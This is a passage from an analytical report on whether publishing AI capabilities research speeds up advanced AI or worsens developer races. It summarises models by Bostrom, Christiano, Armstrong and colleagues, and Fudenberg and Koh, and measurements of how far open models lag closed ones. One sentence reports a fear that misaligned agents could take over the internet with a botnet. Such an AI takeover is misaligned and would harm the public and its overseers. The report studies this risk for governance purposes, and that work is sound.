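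Ord called himself an advocate for progress and didn't claim that advancing it is bad. He said that if advancing everything were harmful, it might still be good to advance some kinds of progress, such as moral or institutional progress, ahead of others. Advancing the other kinds alone would then be even worse than advancing everything. Someone who accepts this reasoning has a particular reason to object to publishing capabilities research, because it advances technology and mostly leaves institutions where they were.

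### The case for hurrying and then waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper contains the most developed case for speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. They could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If an immediate launch would kill everyone with probability x, it would still raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

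That figure is so high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33 per cent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas a publication changes the launch date. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting gains little.

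He then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects moderate progress before AGI exists, while researchers have to work with theories and weaker systems. Once they can study AGI itself, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of somewhat slower gains, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI sooner than by default and then pause before deploying it widely.

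Publishing helps people reach AGI sooner, which Bostrom's plan favors, but it could also undermine the pause the plan depends on. Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness could make it impossible for the leading developer to pause without losing its lead. He also doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI becomes possible, and thinks that small changes in the length of the pause plausibly matter more.

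Bostrom also deliberately limits *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to people now alive. In a comment on the LessWrong version, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct approach, or endorse it all things considered. He had planned a second analysis focused on reducing the risk to humanity's survival, but set it aside. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers humanity as a whole, and describes as surprising how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept still larger risks.

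Not everyone alive today expects to gain from getting advanced AI sooner. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### What a speed-up gives back later

So far we have taken a speed-up to mean that every later milestone comes sooner by the same amount. That leaves out clawback, the slowdown in progress once the easy gains are gone. Christiano discussed clawback in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), where he argued for publishing more about the capabilities of language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step.

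Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on agents, cheap improvements would be left unmade, and investors would rush to exploit them once agents became valuable. This backlog is called an overhang, and making some of the improvements early shrinks it. He saw a similar effect with chips. A company that buys all the available processors can train a bigger model next year, but must then wait for the manufacturer to make more, and after that for new factories.

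Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later. He also guessed that a day with very powerful AI systems would be worth about two days in 2023, because far more people would be working on the risks and they could study failures in systems much closer to the dangerous ones. He thought the difference was larger for policy, because governments react mainly to what AI can do.

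Suppose that without any speed-up, powerful systems appear in month 36 and dangerous ones in month 60. That leaves 36 early months and 24 late ones. If late months count double, the total value of the time is 36 + 2 × 24 = 84. If early progress is then sped up by 12 months, and the later slowdown adds back six, powerful systems appear in month 24 and dangerous ones in month 54. That leaves 24 early months and 30 late ones, for a total of 24 + 2 × 30 = 84. The total value is unchanged, although dangerous systems arrive six months sooner.

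In general, let s be the initial speed-up in months, c the fraction that developers later give back, and v the value of a late month relative to an early one. People lose s early months and gain c × s late ones, so the net effect, measured in early months, is

s × (c × v − 1).

A speed-up of s months breaks even when c × v = 1, although the date is still s × (1 − c) months earlier. Christiano was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9, a range that allows almost any conclusion. The table shows the results for a 12-month speed-up.

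| Fraction given back (c) | Months by which the date moves forward | Value of a late month needed to break even | Net effect if late months count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | no value is enough | −12 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 4 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | +9.6 |

This doesn't justify speeding up AI in general. In a footnote, Christiano pointed out that c must average zero over all forms of progress, because if all progress came a day sooner, the final date would also come exactly a day sooner. He expected c to be positive for most software research, which would give time back, and well below zero for improvements in the quality and quantity of computing hardware, which would take more time away.

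He also thought the overhang mattered less for research that makes language models more efficient than it did for agents, so his calculation offers a weaker defense of a paper about an optimizer. If c is 0.25 for Muon and the initial speed-up is 3.1 months, the date comes about 2.3 months earlier. Even if late months count double, the net loss is about 1.6 early months.

Rediscovery is an extreme form of clawback, since it cancels the whole speed-up. But that doesn't by itself make the publication beneficial. If the other laboratory would have found the same result before powerful systems appeared, neither powerful nor dangerous systems arrive any sooner, so there are no extra late months between the two. People gain only if the publication brings powerful systems forward without doing the same for dangerous ones.

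### Conjecture's objection

Conjecture had already objected that there is no clear distinction between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities, because getting more out of an existing model makes AI more capable. Conjecture added that nobody has a good theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, so each advance risks disaster, even when it comes from an existing model.

The objection works against anyone who thinks that closing an overhang does no harm. It doesn't refute Christiano, who counted the whole speed-up as a harm before subtracting the benefit of a smaller overhang. Shah gave a similar reply, saying Christiano's point was that new capabilities have the side benefit of reducing an overhang.

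Another commenter objected more persuasively that closing an overhang is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it early has no lasting effect on later progress. In practice, publication brings new money and follow-up work, which make c smaller. The commenter also imagined a case in which an overhang was the only thing holding back AGI. Closing it would then bring AGI at once, with no later slowdown.

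Christiano didn't recommend speeding up AI for the sake of clawback. He tentatively thought better agents would be good on balance, partly because people can follow the steps an agent takes, but he strongly discouraged anyone from improving them as a way to make AI safer. He was more confident that the world would be safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers, because further progress would have been harder to make and easier to regulate. In his reply to Conjecture, he guessed that faster progress had changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3.

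### Whether later months are still worth more

Christiano's calculation depends on when the valuable months come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests that they have begun. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" of information about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and they used that time for alignment.

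This supports Christiano's prediction that time would become more valuable, but it weakens the case for publishing now. Someone who sped up AI in 2023 gave up less valuable months in the hope of gaining more valuable ones later, but the months given up by doing so in late 2026 are already valuable. To break even with c at 0.5, the months gained must be worth twice as much as those. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, which could provide some months that valuable, but only if developers hold back long enough to use it.

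There may also be too little time left for a slowdown to recover much of the lost time. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 Christiano thought that once AI systems did much of the research, their labour would make later time more valuable but also harder to recover, and that the two effects cancelled out.

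Amodei does not estimate how far the risk would fall, and he is talking about time that researchers use for alignment. A month lost when a publication brings advanced AI sooner is an ordinary month, in which developers spend much of their effort on other things. It is probably worth less than a month of the slowdown he proposes, though still more than a month in 2023 if he is right about the models.

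Amodei's critics doubt that a year or two would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down during what he called the most treacherous stretch. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which probably requires an agreement with China.

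Lifland thinks a few months either way matter less than whether governments reach such an agreement. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and that putting off one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If progress were steady, a published method that doubled efficiency could bring the date forward by three months, as calculated earlier, and cancel the waiting period's whole two-month delay. The shift would probably be smaller in Lifland's scenario, where AI progresses faster.

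## How a smaller lead reduces safety

A leading developer can finish its safety work and still launch first only if its lead is longer than the work takes. Bostrom gave the example of a control method that takes six more months to design, build and test once the rest of the AI system works. A developer eight months ahead of its nearest rival has time to do that. If published capabilities research brings the rival three months closer, the lead shrinks to five months. The developer must then either launch with the work unfinished or let a possibly less careful rival overtake it.

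Losing those three months matters because the safety work happens to take six months. A developer with a 20-month lead could lose three months and still finish, while one with a two-month lead couldn't have finished anyway. If safety work comes in large blocks like this, most small losses of lead change nothing and a few are decisive. But nobody knows beforehand how long the work will take, so any loss of lead makes it somewhat more likely that the developer won't finish in time.

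A safety method can also make a system less effective. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and that a developer could therefore use only with a large lead. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a method that wastes half of a developer's effective compute sets it back roughly three months, and one that wastes 99 per cent sets it back roughly 20 months. Bostrom thought the leader might have to accept such a slowdown only until somebody found a better control method or the leader had organised enough international cooperation to keep faster, unsafe systems out of use.

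Both problems get worse with more rivals close behind, because only one of them has to go ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing that, the chance that at least one does rises from 10 per cent with one rival to 65 per cent with ten.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this concern mathematically. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

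A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, or how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as

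s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

For example, suppose enmity (e) is 1, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the follower's is 0.6. The lead is 0.4, so the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader took any more precautions, the follower could drop all of its own and win. If enmity were 0.5, the leader's safety would be 0.8 and the risk 20 per cent.

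### Adding a publication to the model

The following example applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to publication, which they didn't do themselves. In it, somebody finds a method that adds 0.2 to the capability of any team that has it, and e is 1 throughout.

| What happens | Leader | Follower | Lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds the method | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| An outsider publishes it | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
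| The leader finds it and keeps it | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The leader finds it and publishes it | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The follower finds it and keeps it | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The follower finds it and publishes it | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |

When the leader publishes, it gives up an advantage that it would have used for safety, so the risk is 20 points higher than if it had kept the method. When the follower publishes, the risk is 20 points lower, because the leader also gets the method and recovers its old lead. When the outsider publishes, the risk doesn't change. In this model, publication raises the risk only if it narrows the lead, which depends on who would otherwise have been the only one with the method.

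A follower that keeps a method secret creates the most danger when the method brings it exactly level with the leader. If the method were worth 0.4, the teams would be level, neither would take any precautions, and a disaster would be certain. If it were worth 0.8, the follower would take the lead by 0.4, and the risk would be back at 60 per cent.

The model determines which team finishes first but not when, so it leaves out the harm in the timeline argument, which is that advanced AI arrives sooner. All three publications bring the date forward compared with no discovery, because every team can do more than before. The winning score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in each case, which suggests an earlier finish if we assume that a higher score means finishing sooner. If the leader keeps the method secret, the winning score stays at 0.6, because the leader uses the whole gain for safety.

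These results also assume that both teams gain equally. If the leader already had the outsider's method, only the follower gains, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If the method raises each team's capability by a fifth, perhaps because a team with more chips gets more out of it, the leader reaches 1.2 and the follower only 0.72. The lead grows to 0.48 and the risk falls to 52 per cent. The model can't show whether real publications narrow leads.

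Publication might also lower e, since Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. In the example, the leader's publication would have to lower e from 1 to about 0.67 to bring the risk down to 40 per cent, the level under secrecy. That is a lot to expect from one paper, but a lasting policy of openness could plausibly do more. Bostrom thought developers would have less reason to put speed before safety if they expected to share the benefits even after losing the race. He also noted that a developer who can stop publishing at any time hasn't made a credible promise to share.

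### More developers, and more information

Publication can bring new developers into the race. In the example, a newcomer at 0.5 makes no difference, because the follower at 0.6 is already closer to the leader, but a newcomer at 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.2 and raises the risk to 80 per cent.

To study this more generally, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, teams differ greatly in capability, so cutting precautions has less effect on who wins. They compared three situations, in which the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster that their formulas imply for μ = 1.5.

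| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

When every team's capability is public, extra teams add risk by reducing the leader's average lead over the second-best team. With n teams, that average is μ/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for two teams and 0.25 for five when μ = 1.5. If e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the risk is about 50 per cent with two teams and 75 per cent with five. The two-team risk is slightly above 50 per cent because safety can't exceed 1, even when the lead does.

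A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose its precautions by their average effect. If it cuts them by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), which is 0.75 for two teams and 0.3 for five. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It describes companies poorly now that they compare their models on public benchmarks.

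When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risks. Adding teams can then lower the overall risk instead of raising it, because a weak team rarely wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 5, the formulas give a risk of 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

Publication may affect the spread in capability between teams. Bostrom expected shared algorithms to narrow the gap. One can represent this as a smaller μ, although Armstrong and colleagues didn't. With two teams, e = 1 and public capabilities, lowering μ from 1.5 to 1 raises the risk from 52 to 67 per cent.

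The model's finding that information is dangerous applies to information about how capable each team is, not to published methods. A company can use a rival's training method to build a better model, whereas the rival's benchmark score only shows it how close the race is. With two teams and e = 1, making capabilities public adds only two percentage points of risk compared with the case where each team knows only its own. In the earlier example, a method that reached only the follower added 20 percentage points.

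Many papers reveal both a method and what it achieved, but a developer can disclose one without the other. Bostrom argued that openness about capabilities would help society prepare and let a government see when it had to intervene to keep control of advanced AI. He expected that sharing science and code, however, would spread development across more organisations and countries, making it harder for any government to take over.

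### Races that luck can decide

In the Armstrong model, even the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that certainty with a probability. They model two states that compete to build a powerful military technology, and each has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety. State i beats state j with probability

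e^(m × k_i) / (e^(m × k_i) + e^(m × k_j)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is how *decisive* the race is. At m = 0 each side has an even chance whatever it does. A performance advantage of 0.4 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning at m = 1 and an 88 per cent chance at m = 5. As m grows without limit, the result becomes the same as in the Armstrong model.

When the race is less decisive, a state gains less by cutting precautions and usually keeps more of them. At very low m, both states choose complete safety however close they are. Publishing a method that closes the gap then does not reduce safety, so the race argument holds only if the race is fairly decisive.

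Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities helps. A weak state that knows only its own capability may take large risks to keep up with a rival it can't realistically beat. If capabilities are public, it can see that it has lost the race, and both sides can be careful. But if the two are nearly level, they can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the benefit outweighs this danger unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with high enmity, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at a decisiveness of about m = 6, where a performance advantage of 0.4 already gives a 92 per cent chance of winning.

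Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low while researchers are still searching through many uncertain ideas, and high when a technology is a refinement of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates improved and a bomb looked achievable, governments spent far more and scientists began to conceal their work. If this is right, a paper that turns an uncertain line of research into a reliable method could make developers less careful even if it helps them all equally, because they would know better what they could gain from a little extra effort. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't draw that conclusion about publication, and their model treats m as fixed.

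The paper illustrates the effects of information with two other cases from the Cold War. After the Soviet leader Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production in 1957, the United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik showed publicly that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The first case represents a large gap with private information, and the second a small gap with public information. But both episodes began in October 1957 between the same two countries, so they are hardly independent tests, and the number of missiles a country builds isn't a direct measure of how carefully it builds them.

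In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that top AI laboratories regularly publish capabilities results and still invest significantly in safety, which they take to contradict the Armstrong model. This is doubtful, because the model predicts little safety only when leads are small compared with enmity, and a company that invests a lot in safety might have invested more with a larger lead. The researchers end by warning readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own.

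### When the follower causes the disaster

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions because they assume nothing dangerous happens until somebody builds the first advanced AI. In practice, a developer that loses the race may still test or deploy something dangerous during it. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by using a weighted average of the two sides' safety, in which the winner's safety gets between half and all of the weight.

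The more the loser's safety counts towards overall safety, the higher the risk. This is partly because the loser is usually the less capable side, which tends to take less care. Each side's own precautions also protect it less when the outcome depends on its rival's too, so both cut back. Even if neither side cut back, the risk would rise in the earlier example, where the follower takes no precautions. Giving the follower's safety a quarter of the weight would lower overall safety from 0.4 to 0.3 and raise the risk from 60 to 70 per cent.

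When followers can also cause disasters, a larger lead isn't always safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A rival desperate not to lose may take more risks if it falls behind. Publishing a method that helped that rival catch up would then reduce the risk it poses, though the leader might become less careful in response.

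An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the first half of that reasoning. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game of this kind, designed by Domingos and Han. Each round, a company advances 1 step if it plays safe and 1.5 steps if it doesn't, so a company two steps behind a safe opponent needs four unsafe rounds to catch up. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front wins a prize. Unsafe choices raise the chance that a company loses everything it has earned. That risk falls on the company alone, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm its rivals and the public. People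 may be more reckless when others share the loss, or more careful when lives are at stake, so the experiments can't show how large any real-world effect would be.

Enmity may also differ between rivals. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in their reasoning the leader's safety depends only on the follower's enmity. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0 and the follower's is 0.6, with an enmity of 0.5. The leader could then choose a safety level of 0.8. But if a third team has a capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, it would cut its own safety to win whenever the leader chose a level above 0.5. The leader would therefore have to lower its safety to 0.5 because of a team further behind than the follower. A method that reached only this third team and raised its capability to 0.55 would cut the leader's safety to 0.45, although the gap between the top two had not changed.

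### Whether safety costs speed

All these race models assume that a developer has to give up some speed or performance to be safer. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has often improved safety, because companies under pressure to release new models also have a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. RLHF fits his argument because it is a safety technique that also made models more useful.

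Even without a lead, every developer has a reason to adopt a measure that makes its model both safer and more competitive, and publishing the measure would help others adopt it. The Armstrong model is better understood as covering only the precautions that would still put a developer at a disadvantage after the profitable ones have been adopted, such as six months of extra testing or protection against a danger that customers never see. If profitable measures remove most of the danger, a smaller lead matters less than the Armstrong model implies. But customers reward behaviour they can observe, and a system that behaves well in ordinary use could still be dangerous in rare situations or once it becomes more capable.

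### Developers who can respond to each other

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety once and can't react to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). There is no final winner. Each firm continuously earns profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

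In their model, both firms are safe while the more advanced firm's capability stays below a threshold, which rises at a fixed speed g as safety research and institutions improve. If that firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Against racing to AGI* describes a similar toy model by Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while the capability it can handle safely exceeds the capability it has built.

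Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger in an effective hazard rate, λ, and find three ranges:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
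- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They set λ at 0.9, in the middle range, and start the leader at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.10. If the leader races, its total future profit is 0.345, measured against its current rate of profit. If it slows down to let the follower catch up and the follower then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340. But if both firms keep to a safe pace once they are level, the model's formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

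In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can always slow down, and a smaller lead can make it more careful because it has less to give up by doing so. With the same numbers, a leader would rather race than slow down immediately if its lead were more than about 0.29, even though its rival would cooperate after catching up. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a larger lead lets the leader take more care without losing. The Armstrong model seems closer to a contest for one decisive prize, and Fudenberg and Koh's to companies that expect to share a market for years.

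In the second model, a publication could still cause a race without changing the gap between the firms. When the firms are level and only slightly above the safety threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race. A published method that advances both firms equally moves both further above the threshold, possibly so far that neither is willing to pause. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss publication, but in their model, research that only brings advanced AI sooner could lead to a race.

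Fudenberg and Koh also discuss hidden progress, and their result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues. If each firm sees its rival's capability only after a delay of L months, a firm can secretly race for L months and gain a lead worth L × (1 − g) months of full-speed development. With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, that is three months. In the middle range of danger, a long enough delay can make a safe pace impossible to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay. An evaluator can report how capable a model is without revealing how the company trained it, so this openness needn't help a rival catch up.

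Other recent models differ on whether the size of the lead matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each country tries to maximize its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and that alignment work slows capability growth. It concludes that both countries cut alignment work to the minimum, but this is weak support for the race argument. In the model, the gain from cutting alignment work is the same whether the rival is close or far behind, so a publication that narrows the lead doesn't change how much either country does. The formula also has no term for a disaster, so even a country with no rival would choose the minimum.

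*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a shared disaster, but both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, whatever they invest. In this model, competition can make them launch too early, as Bostrom feared, but it can't make them spend less on safety research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) accounts for the leader's advantage, the uncertainty of the race and the size of the prize, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

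*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three parts of the incentive to race: a preference for earlier rewards, the harm that one laboratory's risk does to others, and the contest itself. A smaller lead would presumably affect mainly the contest. A laboratory that is reckless because it discounts the future, or because other people bear most of the danger, would still be reckless with a comfortable lead.

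Publishing methods could also affect safety by making AI systems more alike. Bostrom expected open development to do this, because different laboratories could use the same code and algorithms. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are closely correlated. But they also find that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments.

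*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to putting both arguments into one model. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

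Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below that critical number. Publishing a method that cuts everyone's costs is roughly like giving every firm more resources, though this comparison is this report's own. If the comparison holds, publishing such a method would always bring AGI sooner but could either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

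## Whether publishing a method changes how rivals behave

Publishing a method can leave a race unchanged. Suppose one developer has ten times as much computing power as its nearest rival, and a university publishes an optimizer that doubles what each can do with its chips. The leader still has a tenfold advantage, which is worth about ten months of progress if effective computing power grows 15-fold a year (G = 15). Neither developer has a new reason to cut its testing, so an objection to the paper would have to be that it brings advanced AI sooner.

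The claim that publishing capabilities research doesn't worsen a race is true in a case like this, where four conditions hold:

- Every serious developer gets the method at about the same time and gains about equally from it.
- No developer already had the method and owed part of its lead to the others' ignorance.
- Nobody new joins the race because of it.
- No developer feels pressed to answer it.

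The race doesn't always get worse when one of these conditions fails. If a method triples the leader's effective compute but only doubles the follower's, a tenfold gap becomes a fifteenfold one, and the leader has more room to be careful. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the transformer as a real example of a method that saves more for developers with more compute.

The second condition is the hardest to check because outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Google already had an optimizer as good as Muon when the Moonlight results came out. If they did, only their rivals gained from the publication.

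Equal access also depends on when the method is published. If it is published before anyone has used it, everyone gets the same start. But Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a closed model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

### When followers catch up

Publishing a method narrows the lead, and so puts pressure on the leader's safety work, only if a follower uses the method to train a better model and gains more from it than the leader does.

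Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers much more than leaders. Large laboratories also read the academic literature and study open models, and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI thinks copied methods are unlikely to make up for that difference. If leaders keep their methods private while developers of open models publish theirs, publication could even increase the leaders' advantage.

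*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a simple model in which knowledge flows mainly to the follower. The follower advances through its own research, and each month it also closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap to the leader by picking up what the leader has learned.

As a simplified example, suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month and the follower gains 6 through its own work. (In the paper, research speeds up as capability grows.) If δ is 10 per cent, the gap settles at 40 points, because the follower then gains another 4 points a month from the leader and keeps pace. If publication raises δ to 20 per cent, the gap settles at 20 points. If the leader then pauses for safety work, the follower catches up in 5.1 months in the first case and 2.6 months in the second.

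The leader could regain the longer pause by building a bigger lead beforehand, but it would have to advance at nearly 17 points a month instead of 10. So faster diffusion can give a leader a reason to hurry even if it intends to stop and be careful later. The example assumes that publishing a method doubles δ, but nobody has measured this effect. In the model, δ covers any transfer of knowledge from the leader, published or not.

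### How far behind open models are

The best available measurements compare open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Epoch AI compared them daily from January to May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On average, the best open model matched the best model in the world from four months earlier, counting scores within statistical error as equal. If the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier model, the average lag was six months. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

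In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of leading open-weight models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network attack.

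A third analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks to measure how many months after a closed model first reached a given score an open model first did. The lag was about twice as long on benchmarks with private questions, probably because developers of open models train more towards the public ones.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 4 (6 on the stricter test) | Up from 3 |
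| AISI | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 | Down from 6 to 10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | Up since January 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | Up since January 2025 |

The trends differ, perhaps because AISI tested only cyber skills and reported on only two recent models. All the figures also describe the past. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and its results don't show how long open models will take to match them.

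The next test case was Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the model rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, ten weeks after Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on developing cyber exploits, it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

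### What the lag says about publication

A short lag doesn't show that followers caught up because of published methods. They have several other ways to learn from a leader, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may be the most important. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 100 billion tokens. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold compute gap, narrowing it severalfold. A company can distill any model it can buy access to, even if the developer has published nothing about its methods.

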